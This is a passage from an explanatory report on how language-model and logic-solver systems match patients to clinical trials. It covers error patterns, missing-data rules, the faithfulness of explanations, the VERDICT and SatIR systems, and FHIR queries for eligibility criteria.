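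In one set of questions about hospital notes, the reference answer was "insufficient information" 142 times. Qwen prematurely gave a definite answer to 128 of these questions and JEV to 61. JEV made the opposite mistake more often. On patient summaries from the original TrialGPT study, it answered "insufficient" to 80 of the 495 questions that had a definite "met" or "not met" answer, compared with 25 for Qwen. A more cautious model makes fewer premature decisions but leaves staff with more questions that could have been answered from the record.

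### Dates, negations and exclusion criteria

A criterion with a time limit needs an exact date, but notes often give only a rough one. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who has had radiotherapy in the past six weeks, and a note from 30 June records that Ruth finished hers "last month". That could be 30 to 60 days earlier. The right answer is "unknown", but a model that assumes a date will label the criterion "met" or "not met".

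*SatIR* (2026) describes a trial-search system that deals with this by giving each fact two time windows, one for when it certainly held and one for when it may have held. A patient meets an inclusion criterion if the possible window overlaps the criterion's period, but is ruled out by an exclusion criterion only if the certain window overlaps it. Ruth's radiotherapy may have fallen within the six weeks, but this isn't certain, so she stays on the list and somebody has to check the date.

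Timing errors can be very common when language models read long notes. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), researchers used a language model to build timelines from 52 notes about mental-health patients. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors, spread across the timelines for 50 of the 52 notes. A second model checked the timelines and reported 602 errors, but it missed 169 of the 175 errors where a timeline gave a fact too specific a time. Most of these concerned medicines that patients had taken before admission. The task wasn't trial matching, but many eligibility criteria depend on when a patient took a drug.

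Claessens and colleagues, by contrast, found no errors in the timing of events relative to the meeting at which specialists discussed the patient. Their models read only one report per patient, so they had fewer dates to confuse. The models did have trouble recognising which past events still mattered and handling recently resolved conditions.

Negation is difficult partly because one word can negate a long passage. In the chest-pain case, a denial applied to a list that ran over several lines, and the patient did have abdominal pain. Ghosh and colleagues report that language models were good at recognising diseases and measurements but still weak on negation, though the evidence they cite is from 2024.

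Exclusion criteria add another reversal, because a patient who meets one is ineligible. In an invented example, a criterion excludes anyone who "has not recovered from the side effects of earlier treatment", and the patient's note records that numbness in the feet has resolved. The right label is "not met", so this criterion does not exclude the patient. A model that detects the side effect but misses the recovery will answer "met". Another may identify the recovery correctly but still answer "met" because it treats the word as meaning that the patient qualifies. He and colleagues guarded against this confusion by telling both models that "met" on an exclusion criterion does not mean eligible.

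Software can make the same mistakes before it reads any patient's record. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini that translates written criteria into formal logic. Another language model audited the translations of 348 criteria from 40 trials and judged 328 (94.3%) fully correct. Of the 20 faulty translations, eight had the wrong nesting or "if" structure, seven mishandled a negation, four left out a condition and one changed a condition's meaning. The audit may have missed other faults, since the checking model in *CliniCIRCA* overlooked almost every error of one type.

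### Treatment history, multi-arm trials and scattered facts

Cancer trials often limit the number of previous lines of therapy, meaning successive courses of treatment for the disease, and a model can miscount them. Suppose Ruth had chemotherapy after an operation years ago, before her cancer spread, and has since taken osimertinib. A trial that allows one previous line for metastatic disease would accept her, because only osimertinib counts. A model that counts every treatment in her record would find two lines and reject her. Fang and colleagues gave TrialGPT 2.0 specific instructions for counting lines at two of their sites, but elsewhere it had only the patient's description and the trial's wording.

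Multi-arm trials test several treatments under one protocol, and each arm can have its own criteria. Suppose one arm is for patients with EGFR-mutated cancer who have never taken osimertinib, and another is for patients with a different mutation whose cancer grew despite the drug. Ruth has the mutation for the first arm and the treatment history for the second, so she can't join either. A system that pools the criteria could wrongly accept her. Requiring patients to satisfy every arm would be the opposite mistake and would reject almost everyone. TrialGPT 2.0 checks whether the patient fits at least one arm, but Fang and colleagues still list complex multi-arm trials among the cases where it most needs to improve.

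Other errors arise because the relevant facts are far apart in the record. The platelet count in the table looked like evidence of a blood disorder until a later entry gave another explanation. A system that retrieves only the passage with the abnormal result will miss that explanation. *Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (Wong, 2023) found that GPT-4 could already extract complicated "and", "or" and "not" logic from trial criteria, but was weaker at organising facts from records that covered a long period. Newer models can process much more text at once, but they still depend on the search step to find the right documents. An agent that queries coded fields can also miss a fact by requesting the wrong code.

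### Long criteria

Claessens and colleagues checked whether any features of a criterion predicted disagreement between the models and the oncologists, and found that only length did. Disagreement became more frequent as the number of words (p = 0.02) and characters (p < 0.01) rose. Both associations remained in an analysis that adjusted for other factors. Word and character counts measure nearly the same thing, so these results are better read as one finding.

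Length probably matters because long criteria tend to contain several conditions. One of He and colleagues' cases involved a complex syndrome that could be met in more than one way, each with its own requirements. The patient had several of the symptoms, but the summary didn't say how long they had lasted. Qwen answered "met", apparently accepting a partial match. Splitting a long criterion into short questions might help, provided the software combines the answers correctly. VERDICT's nesting errors show that this step can also fail.

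### Errors that better instructions might fix

Weng and colleagues studied how to find trials for a single patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Two of the researchers searched ClinicalTrials.gov by hand to produce a "human benchmark" of the patient's eligibility, then compared it with the results of a simple process using a language model given no examples or special training. The model's sensitivity was 81.1%, its specificity 89.3% and its positive predictive value 86.5%. These figures imply that the human benchmark counted nearly half of the trials as suitable, which makes the positive predictive value higher than it would be if fewer were suitable.

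The researchers analysed the model's written reasoning in the eligibility disagreements to find recurring patterns and judge how severe the errors were. They concluded that better prompts and better access to information could reduce about 73% of the errors. This is encouraging, because a hospital can change a prompt or supply a missing document much more easily than it can improve a model. But the 73% is an estimate, not a measured improvement. All the errors also concern one patient, so a single misunderstanding of the patient's history could account for several of them.

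### Reading the criteria too literally

At the Chicago tumour board, clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 searched for trials separately, and the board then chose from both lists. In three cases, every trial the board recommended came only from the clinicians' list. Fang and colleagues examined why the system had not listed those trials.

TrialGPT 2.0 ruled one patient out of a trial of first-line treatment because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy after mistaking the lung lesions for metastases from a different cancer. The clinicians realised that the lung tumour was still effectively untreated.

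Another trial strongly matched the patient's tumour markers. Its protocol required that the cancer had progressed on a particular drug and that the patient had received no other treatment since. This patient had received one. TrialGPT 2.0 rejected the trial, but the clinicians kept it as a reasonable option to discuss.

The last patient was in poor general health, with severe illnesses including advanced dementia. The system ranked several biologically relevant trials low for this reason, but the clinicians again kept them for discussion.

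Fang and colleagues say the system applied the criteria too literally in all three cases, but only the case of the misdiagnosed patient looks like a clear reasoning error. In the case of the intervening treatment, the system read the protocol correctly, and the patient didn't qualify under the rules as written. The dementia case is harder to judge, because clinicians elsewhere in the study turned down trials for patients who were too frail. The researchers didn't follow patients as far as enrolment, so it's unclear whether any of the three could have joined.

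TrialGPT 2.0 also made the opposite error and put unsuitable trials in its top category. Fang and colleagues sorted clinicians' comments on these trials by the main objection. Some trials were for the wrong disease or tumour marker, or had a protocol requirement the patient didn't meet. Others offered little benefit, conflicted with the planned order of treatments or had the wrong purpose, such as an imaging study for someone who needed treatment. Reading the criteria more accurately should prevent many errors of the first kind, but avoiding the others requires clinical judgement about what the patient needs.

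### How errors add up

If errors were independent, a system with the original TrialGPT's accuracy on single criteria (87.3%) would judge every criterion correctly in a trial with 20 criteria only about 7% of the time (0.873^20 ≈ 0.07). It would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each criterion to do so 90% of the time.

In practice, errors cluster in certain patient-trial pairs. For 100 pairs with 20 criteria each, 87.3% accuracy means that 254 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, only about seven pairs would have none. If they all fell in 40 pairs with confusing records, the other 60 pairs would be entirely correct at the same accuracy per criterion.

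One misread fact can cause several errors for the same patient. If a model overlooks Ruth's osimertinib, it will probably get every criterion about that drug wrong. A misread criterion can also affect every patient considered for a trial. VERDICT translates each criterion once and reuses the translation, so a single fault recurs throughout that trial. Its audit lists ten errors in whole decisions, five of which involved a condition whose meaning had changed. Only one of the 348 criteria had that fault, so a single bad translation may have affected several patients. Before searching thousands of records for one trial, a hospital should therefore have someone check how the software has interpreted the criteria.

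Many errors also do not change the eligibility verdict. If a patient fails three criteria and the system detects only one of those failures, it still rejects the patient. In another of He and colleagues' cases, both models labelled an exclusion criterion about reproduction "not met" for an older adult. The reference label was "not applicable", but neither label excludes the patient.

If the software rejects anyone who appears to fail a single criterion, errors on individual criteria are much more likely to cause a wrong overall judgement for eligible patients than for ineligible ones. Suppose a trial has 20 criteria, the system has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a patient on each one they meet, and errors are independent. It will then reject 33% of eligible patients (1 − 0.98^20). Suppose it also has a 20% chance of overlooking each criterion a patient truly fails. A patient who fails three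 criteria will be wrongly matched less than 1% of the time, because the system must overlook all three. For a patient who fails only one, the figure is about 14%, since the system must overlook that failure and also pass the patient on the other 19 criteria. Because strict rejection tends to make eligible patients miss trials, there is good reason to rank trials or send doubtful cases to a person instead.

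The effects of errors can be much milder when a system classifies each trial as a whole into one of three categories. In results from the National Cancer Institute, TrialGPT 2.0 put 99 of 900 patient-trial pairs in the wrong category. Only 11 of these were complete reversals, with eight clearly unsuitable trials placed in the top category and three suitable ones in the bottom. The other 88 errors were one category out, so a reviewer who also looked at the middle category would have had a chance to correct many of them.

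### Comparing false matches and missed trials

A false match wastes staff time and may raise a patient's hopes or lead to an unnecessary journey. Clinicians and formal screening should catch most false matches before the patient receives any treatment. The dangerous false matches involve facts that nobody checks again. For example, if only a letter from another hospital mentions a patient's old lung disease, the patient could enter a trial of a drug that is unsafe for them.

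Missed trials are harder to discover because staff rarely read the records software rejects. The patient never learns that the option existed, and the trial loses a participant. Missing a trial matters most for patients with few alternatives and little time. Median survival among the pancreatic-cancer patients in Nancy was nine months, so a trial missed at the first meeting might not be available later.

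Whether the software should drop a doubtful match depends on the harm of checking an unsuitable match (F) and the harm of missing a suitable one (M). A match is worth checking when its probability of being suitable is above F / (F + M). If missing a suitable trial is 19 times as bad as a wasted check, staff should check any match with more than a 5% chance of being suitable. Faster checks reduce F and justify a longer list, which is one attraction of tools such as the pre-filled form at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

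*SatIR*'s time windows favour false matches over missed trials, as does the rule in Nancy that an unanswered criterion shouldn't exclude a patient. But if the list of matches becomes so long that staff stop reading it, they will miss suitable trials anyway.

Reviewers may not recognise a false match, because a model can explain a wrong decision coherently. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, 2024) reported that a model gave coherent explanations for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a decision is right, and reviewers need to check the patient's record.

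### When the human is wrong

Most of these studies treat a disagreement with human reviewers as the model's error, and Weng and colleagues explicitly define errors this way. But reviewers also make mistakes, including very simple ones. In Kern's test of TrialTriage, human reviewers made 150 classifications of 30 invented patients and got five wrong. Two reviewers accepted an 83-year-old for a trial with an age limit of 80. Another accepted a patient whose liver enzyme level was 57, although the upper limit of normal was 40. TrialTriage classified all 30 cases correctly. Fixed rules can easily catch a number outside a limit that a tired person can overlook.

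When a model and a human disagree on a harder case, both answers need rechecking. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* reports such a check for a related task, scoring how many serious illnesses a patient has. GPT-5 disagreed with the human consensus on 51 of 200 cases. A case-by-case review favoured GPT-5 in 17 of them and the humans in 22, and couldn't settle the other 12. When the researchers added scoring guidelines to the prompt, disagreements rose to 61, and the review favoured GPT-5 in only 10. The human answer was right more often in both tests, but counting every disagreement as a GPT-5 error would have overstated how often it was wrong.

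Some disagreements depend on how much inference the rules allow. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model concluded that a person having chemotherapy for colon cancer was between 18 and 95 years old. The researchers counted the answer as wrong because the post didn't give an age, though most recruiters would probably accept it for prescreening. The rules for the original TrialGPT data allow medically well-supported inferences, so the same answer might have counted as correct there.

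How to resolve a disagreement about eligibility depends on what it is about. If it is about a fact, such as the date of a scan, checking the patient's record may settle it. If the record doesn't contain that fact, the right answer is "unknown", and both sides may have been wrong to give a definite one. If the disagreement is about what a criterion means, a majority vote among reviewers is a poor substitute for asking the trial's investigator. For the tumour-board patient who had received another treatment in between, the investigator could have clarified whether that treatment really ruled the patient out.

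## Consistency, missing data and faithful explanations

A system can score well on accuracy and still give different verdicts to two patients whose records are missing the same information. It can also explain a verdict with a reason that did not affect it. If a patient is told she can't join a trial because of her kidney function, that should be the real reason, and another patient with the same kidney test result should get the same answer. Researchers have studied both problems mainly through controlled tests on short, invented case descriptions.

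### Three ways to treat an unrecorded fact

Suppose a hospital checks Ruth against a new trial with four requirements. She must have an EGFR mutation, her cancer must have grown while she was taking osimertinib, and she must not have hepatitis B. Her heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood its main chamber pumps out with each beat, must be at least 50%. Her record confirms the first two requirements but contains no hepatitis test or heart scan.

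| Rule for missing facts | Hepatitis B | Ejection fraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the requirement is satisfied | Absent | At least 50% | Eligible |
| Assume it is not satisfied | Present | Below 50% | Ineligible |
| Leave it open | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided until someone checks |

Ruth's record is the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the rule. A program might instead treat every statement missing from the record as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. It would then treat Ruth as not having hepatitis B, but it would also treat "ejection fraction of at least 50%" as false, making her ineligible. Under this assumption, missing data counts in a patient's favor on exclusion criteria but against them on inclusion criteria.

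*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the September 2026 paper on VERDICT, describes a benchmark case in which the handling of missing data changed the result. A 65-year-old man had signs of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement, and the trial required a scan confirming the clot. Wornow's zero-shot matcher counted the missing scan and blood tests against him and called him ineligible. VERDICT called him eligible, although the only inclusion criterion it could confirm was his age, and listed 12 items to check at the screening visit. Both systems used GPT-4.1, and neither misread the description. The reference label was "eligible", which here meant little more than "not ruled out".

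VERDICT's developers describe the choice of rule as a value judgement. A strict rule excludes patients with sparse records, and how much doctors write down varies with the patient's insurance, language and whether they keep going to the same clinic. The developers couldn't measure this effect because their patients were invented.

Other researchers have also tended to leave criteria undecided when information is missing. The system in *Controlled LLM-based Reasoning for Clinical Trial Retrieval* (2024) can accept a trial even when the model labels some criteria "not enough info". In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025), many research coordinators were reluctant to call a patient definitely ineligible without checking themselves. The researchers did not resolve how to set one general threshold for calling a criterion met or unmet rather than unknown, particularly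 when records are incomplete.

A hospital may need different rules for interpreting different kinds of missing data. If its pharmacy system lists every drug it has dispensed, it didn't dispense a drug that is missing from the list. But a diagnosis missing from its notes may be in another hospital's files.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model may not follow the rule it is told to use. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested this with 320 short scenarios from eight fields, including software deployment and hospital access. Each scenario had three versions with identical facts but different rules for unrecorded facts. The prompt told the model to treat them as unknown, as false, or as false only if they were of certain listed kinds.

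In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depended on the rule. A simple program that always treated missing data the same way could answer 70% of all questions correctly, yet get all three versions right in none of these scenarios. Six language models got all three versions right in between 18% (Llama 4 Scout) and 99% (Llama 4 Maverick) of them. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 96% of all questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 78% of these scenarios.

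Five of the six models were too cautious. When asked to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, they asked for more in 21% to 46% of the cases where the rule already justified a denial. In a clinic, staff would then look for information that the hospital's policy made unnecessary. The sixth model, Llama 4 Maverick, never made this mistake. The scenarios used simple template sentences, and real notes would probably be harder.

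### How VERDICT reaches a verdict

VERDICT uses language models to read the text and a Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT) solver to make the final decision. The solver checks whether a set of logical conditions, including conditions on numbers, can all be true at once.

A language model first translates the trial's criteria into a formula. For Ruth's trial it would be:

mutation AND grew on osimertinib AND NOT hepatitis B AND (ejection fraction ≥ 50)

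Another step searches the record for the facts this formula needs. If the record doesn't settle a condition, VERDICT looks for a policy that does. Suppose the hospital's policy treats any chronic infection missing from the record as absent, but has no rule about heart measurements:

| Condition | Basis | Mark | Value given to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR mutation | Pathology report | Observed | True |
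| Grew on osimertinib | Recent note | Observed | True |
| Hepatitis B | Hospital policy | Imputed | False |
| Ejection fraction ≥ 50 | None | Unresolved | None |

The solver then checks whether the formula can be true given the observed and imputed values. It may pick any value for an unresolved condition, so it can set Ruth's ejection fraction to 55, which makes the verdict "eligible". VERDICT therefore marks such a condition as unresolved, but still judges the patient eligible if some value for it would satisfy the formula.

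A second calculation, called MaxSMT, works out what the verdict depends on. It must satisfy all the trial's criteria but can change the patient's values, with a penalty of one point for each change, and it finds the solution with the lowest total penalty. Ruth's solution has a penalty of zero because none of her known values has to change. It does need an adequate ejection fraction, so VERDICT reports that as an assumption. The assumption is given as the requirement, "at least 50%", because the solver's choice of 55 was arbitrary.

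The solver identifies the pivotal conditions by finding the fewest changes that would make the formula false and so reverse the verdict. Changing any one of Ruth's four values would be enough. Because the solver weights them equally, it could pick her mutation, which is already established, as easily as her heart function, which has not been tested. This matters less than it might because, for eligible patients, the written explanation instead lists the assumptions, which are what staff need to check.

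The calculation is more useful when the patient is ineligible. Suppose a heart scan puts Ruth's ejection fraction at 42%. The formula can no longer be true, so she is ineligible, and the smallest change that would make her eligible again is a rise to at least 50%. If she also tested positive for hepatitis B, the smallest change would include both test results, and her doctor would know that a better heart scan alone wouldn't get her into the trial.

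Finally, a language model turns the solver's output into readable text without changing the verdict.

### Testing whether the stated reason matters

If a system gives certain conditions as the reason for its verdict, changing those conditions should change the verdict. VERDICT's developers call this property self-faithfulness. They measure it with the pivotal flip rate:

pivotal flip rate = altered cases in which the verdict changes / all valid altered cases

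VERDICT's rate is 100% by construction within the formal representation, because the solver picks exactly the conditions that would reverse the verdict if changed. In a harder test that starts from text, the developers took cases that each system had rejected and extracted its stated reasons. GPT-5 then rewrote the patient's description so that those reasons no longer applied, and a second GPT-5 prompt discarded rewrites that were incoherent or created new obstacles. The original system then judged the new description from scratch.

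The results below are for systems running on GPT-4.1. LLMMatch is a single prompt that the developers chose from six candidates as a strong baseline.

| System | Flip rate | Adjusted after a clinician's audit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0–95.0%) |
| Criterion-by-criterion prompt | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0–82.3%) |
| Original TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4–61.4%) |
| LLMMatch, asked what would have to change | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1–66.9%) |
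| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8–67.9%) |
| Wornow's matcher | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4–29.7%) |

Wornow's matcher still rejected about three quarters of the patients after the rewrite removed the reasons it gave for rejecting them. Those reasons may have been true but incomplete rather than invented. If a patient fails three criteria and the explanation mentions only two, fixing those two leaves her ineligible. An incomplete explanation is a problem for a doctor who wants to know what would make the patient eligible.

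VERDICT's lead is less certain than it looks from the raw rates. The GPT-5 check rejected a third of VERDICT's rewritten descriptions, compared with 5% of LLMMatch's. A clinician then audited a sample of the rewrites that passed. Across all systems, including a GPT-5 version of the criterion-by-criterion prompt, 93 of 118 were valid, but only 7 of VERDICT's 15 were. VERDICT's adjusted interval is therefore very wide and overlaps every other system's except that of Wornow's matcher. The developers also tested only changes from ineligible to eligible.

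### Applying one policy to every patient

A separate test measured how often language-model matchers reached the decision that an explicit missing-data policy required. LLMMatch running on GPT-5 did so 70.2% of the time without the policy in its prompt and 67.9% with it. Wornow's matcher improved slightly with the policy, from 62.8% to 66.3%.

The developers then simplified the task for the models. In the simplest version, they applied the policy to each condition in advance, so the model only had to give the final verdict. LLMMatch reached 71.4% and Wornow's matcher 81.1%. The smaller GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5, so using a stronger model helped little here.

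When VERDICT marks the conditions correctly, it always follows the policy, because the solver applies fixed logic to them. This test therefore does not measure how often VERDICT marks them incorrectly. It does show that writing a policy into a prompt is a poor way to enforce it, at least with these models.

### Accuracy and the labels behind it

VERDICT's developers compared its verdicts with reference labels for 552 patient-trial pairs from the SIGIR collection and 363 from TREC 2021. VERDICT had the highest F1 score with every language model they tried:

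| Pairs | Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC 2021 | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC 2021 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC 2021 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

On the SIGIR pairs, the advantage shrinks as the language model gets better, and with GPT-4.1 it is small enough to be due to chance. All six models are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller with current models.

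The SIGIR labels also need careful interpretation. The original labels concern referral, so the developers made new eligibility labels by majority vote among five GPT-5 judges, each with a differently worded prompt. The judges saw reworded explanations from the competing systems alongside each case, which could have influenced their votes.

A clinician checked 32 of the new labels and at first disagreed with 15. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed with each other or with the label, so 15 in 32 isn't the error rate for the whole set. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician switched to the panel's answer in four cases, kept the original objection in one and called ten ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous cases involved missing data. The clinician had read the criteria strictly, while the panel was willing to leave the missing facts for the screening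 visit. A system that handles missing data as the panel does will therefore score better against these labels.

The TREC labels come from human judges and played no part in VERDICT's development. But the developers sampled 1,000 pairs and used only the 363 whose trials already had a formal translation. If the other trials were harder to translate, excluding them favours VERDICT.

With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the TREC label on 59 pairs, and the developers traced the cause of each one:

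| Cause | Pairs |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled a gap in the record differently from the label | 31 |
| The label reflected relevance more than strict eligibility | 14 |
| VERDICT mistranslated the text | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced a criterion that no record could settle | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements were about missing data. The solver makes these easy to find but doesn't resolve them. A hospital that disliked the outcome could change the policy and rerun every case.

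### Which explanations a clinician preferred

The developers also asked a clinician to compare explanations without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of Wornow's matcher in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. In the comparison with LLMMatch, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases and LLMMatch's in three, and called two ties. The ratings of VERDICT and Wornow's matcher differed most on actionability, meaning whether the explanation identified what was unresolved and what would change the decision. VERDICT averaged 5.0 out of 5 and Wornow's matcher 3.1.

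LLMMatch, which doesn't use a solver, wrongly rejected a 10-year-old boy with clear symptoms of sleep apnoea because the trial's criteria didn't explicitly include children. VERDICT found that he met the criteria and listed the facts to confirm, such as his current medicines.

This is a small study, and the reviewing clinician was a co-author who knew its aims. The systems' explanations also look quite different, so the clinician may have recognised them even with the names hidden. More worryingly, in the eight comparisons where the other system agreed with the reference label and VERDICT did not, the clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation five times. Some of those labels may be wrong, but a well-organised explanation can be persuasive whether or not the verdict is right. VERDICT's developers warn that reviewers may check the extracted evidence less carefully because the logic looks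 like a proof. The comparison could not establish what clinicians and research staff more generally want from explanations.

### SatIR and searching by logic

VERDICT takes its way of representing trials from *SatIR*, published in April 2026 by an overlapping team. SatIR uses the same kind of formula for an earlier step, finding candidate trials for a patient. It searches for trials whose formal conditions the patient could satisfy, rather than matching words or meanings.

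Language models translate each trial into formulas in advance, linking medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts. Running a solver on every patient-trial pair would take too long, so SatIR converts the formulas into database conditions. It drops any clause that it can't convert without risking the loss of a true match. A search of 3,621 trials takes about 0.15 seconds per patient. Dropping clauses lets in some unsuitable trials, so a language model then reads the original text and makes the final match.

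SatIR handles missing data by assuming that doctors write down important facts. For each unrecorded condition, a language model judges whether a doctor would have mentioned it, and SatIR then treats the condition as true or false, or leaves it open. For example, a patient whose record lists only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because doctors often leave out "acute", but not a trial for a ruptured appendix, which any doctor would have noted.

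The developers tested SatIR on the 59 SIGIR patients and used GPT-5 to judge which trials were relevant and whether the patient was eligible for them. In a search for treatments for the patient's main complaint, SatIR found 3.25 suitable trials per patient and TrialGPT's search found 2.17, when both returned about 36 trials. The difference was much smaller in the number of patients with at least one suitable trial, which was 39 for SatIR and 35 for TrialGPT.

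Whether SatIR or TrialGPT has higher recall depends on which human labels are used. With SIGIR's original referral labels, SatIR's recall for the same kind of search was 42% and TrialGPT's was 49%, though SatIR's precision was higher. With the official labels on part of the TREC 2022 collection, SatIR found 45% of the eligible trials and TrialGPT found 14%. SatIR's developers argue that the SIGIR labels are incomplete and don't measure eligibility. Both objections are fair, but the TREC labels are also incomplete, because judges labelled only some of the trials.

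### Where the guarantee stops

The solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the formula and the values it receives, but not that they match the original text. If a language model misreads a scan report and records that Ruth's cancer shrank on osimertinib, the verdict will be wrong even though the solver's logic is correct. SatIR's search is similarly proven to return every trial whose formula the patient satisfies. Of 57 clear cases examined in which SatIR had missed a suitable trial, 27 came from mistranslating the patient's description or the trial.

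Adding a solver doesn't improve accuracy by itself either. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a language model writes solver code for each case. The model often has to infer likely values that aren't in the patient's description, and it adds comments to justify them. On the TREC 2021 pairs with GPT-5-mini, this system scored 0.700, while LLMMatch, which uses no solver, scored 0.776. VERDICT did better with the same model, probably in large part because of how it handles the steps before the solver, including separating observed facts from imputed ones.

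*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving conditions unresolved can also lead to wrong matches. For example, a trial may be for people who spend more than half the day in a bed or chair, while a patient's description says that he walks unaided and does his own shopping. If nobody has recorded a formal score for his level of activity, a solver finds no contradiction and accepts him. The paper's system uses a language model to infer such facts from the description before the solver runs. The researchers tested it by weakening or hiding some of the evidence in 100 cases, in two different ways. With the inference step, the system judged 98% of the altered descriptions correctly, compared with 91.5% for the same solver without it. The model may infer too much, so staff should be able to see and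 reject each inference.

Some criteria are hard to formalise at all, such as *SatIR*'s example of "adequate social support for follow-up". A program can store this as a yes-or-no value, but a language model or a person must first decide which value applies, and the solver adds precision only after that difficult judgement. The tumour-board cases in which TrialGPT 2.0 read criteria too literally also suggest that some criteria need judgement. For these, there is a good argument for letting a language model weigh the evidence directly and marking its answer as a judgement for staff to review.

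Qu and colleagues compared their solver-based system with a language model reasoning step by step on 600 patient-trial pairs, then examined a sample of the pairs that only one of them got right. In that sample, the solver did better on numbers and borderline values, while the language model did better on timing, with nine successes to the solver's none. On TREC 2022, the solver-based system rejected more eligible patients. Its average sensitivity was 57%, compared with 82% for step-by-step reasoning, but its specificity was higher, at 90% against 56%.

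These results suggest sending each case to whichever method suits it. Of the 600 pairs, the solver-based system got 446 right and the language model 414, but at least one of them was right on 520. A system that chose between their answers could therefore get at most 520 right, and only if it knew in advance which answer to trust for each pair.

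## What data standards record about eligibility

Solvers and language models can judge a criterion only if they can find the relevant fact. The hospital may have stored that fact as a code or in free text, or may not have recorded it. Standards such as FHIR help with coded facts, so their value for trial matching depends on how many criteria can be judged from coded data.

### One criterion as FHIR queries

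Suppose a trial requires "creatinine clearance of at least 60 mL/min within 14 days and no prior platinum chemotherapy". Creatinine clearance is a measure of kidney function, and the platinum drugs include cisplatin and carboplatin. If Ruth is due to enrol on 20 July 2026, software could check her coded record with four queries:

```
Observation?patient=Ruth&code=CLEARANCE&date=ge2026-07-06&date=le2026-07-20
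MedicationAdministration?patient=Ruth&code=PLATINUM
MedicationRequest?patient=Ruth&code=PLATINUM
Procedure?patient=Ruth&code=CHEMOTHERAPY
```

The word before each question mark is a type of record, and "ge" and "le" set the earliest and latest dates. The words in capitals stand for lists of codes. Test codes come from LOINC, US drug codes from RxNorm, and procedure codes often from SNOMED CT. Oracle's *Quantities*, a guide for programmers, gives 6298-4 as the LOINC code for a potassium test. Clearance needs a list because a laboratory can measure it from a day's urine or estimate it from a blood test, and the two methods have different codes.

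FHIR's publisher is the standards organisation HL7. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* sets out what a coded result should contain in the United States. Ruth's might look like this:

| Field | Ruth's result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final | Software should ignore results marked "entered in error" |
| Category | Laboratory | Separates laboratory results from other observations |
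| Code | LOINC code for creatinine clearance | Identifies the test |
| Patient | Link to Ruth's patient record | Shows whose result it is |
| Date | 10 July 2026 | Falls within the 14 days |
| Value and unit | 72 mL/min | Is above the limit of 60 |

If there is no value, another field can give the reason.

FHIR also allows searches by quantity, but it is safer to fetch every result in the period and compare them afterwards than to search only for values of 60 or more. If the narrower search returned nothing, Ruth's result might have been too low or she might not have had the test. The search could also return a 61 from 7 July and omit a 48 from 15 July.

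Many records contain only the creatinine level in the blood. Software can then estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Ruth is 64, weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 0.9 mg/dL, so her estimated clearance is 59.8 mL/min, just below the limit. If she weighed 62 kg, it would be 61.8 mL/min and she would qualify. The software therefore needs a recent weight as well as a recent blood test. Some laboratories instead report a filtration rate adjusted for body size, which isn't directly comparable with a limit in mL/min.

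The platinum half of the criterion needs three queries because the evidence could be in any of three types of record. An administration record documents a dose, a request documents an order, and a procedure record may mention chemotherapy without naming the drug. Status also matters, because a "completed" dose counts as prior treatment and a "not-done" dose doesn't. "Stopped" is easy to misread. One of HL7's sample records is a cisplatin order stopped because the patient couldn't tolerate the treatment. Software that skipped stopped orders would miss this evidence of platinum exposure, although an order alone doesn't prove that the patient received a dose.

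### Why an empty result does not mean "no platinum"

If the three drug and procedure queries return nothing, Ruth may never have had platinum. But another hospital may have treated her, the only mention may be in a scanned letter, or the drug may be stored under a local name that nobody has linked to RxNorm. If she received a new platinum drug in an earlier trial, it would have no RxNorm code, because RxNorm covers only approved drugs. HL7's *minimal Common Oncology Data Elements (mCODE) Implementation Guide* allows other code systems for trial drugs, but a query restricted to RxNorm would miss drugs recorded that way.

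According to *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises FHIR records, many real FHIR servers omit some types of record or encode the data only partly.

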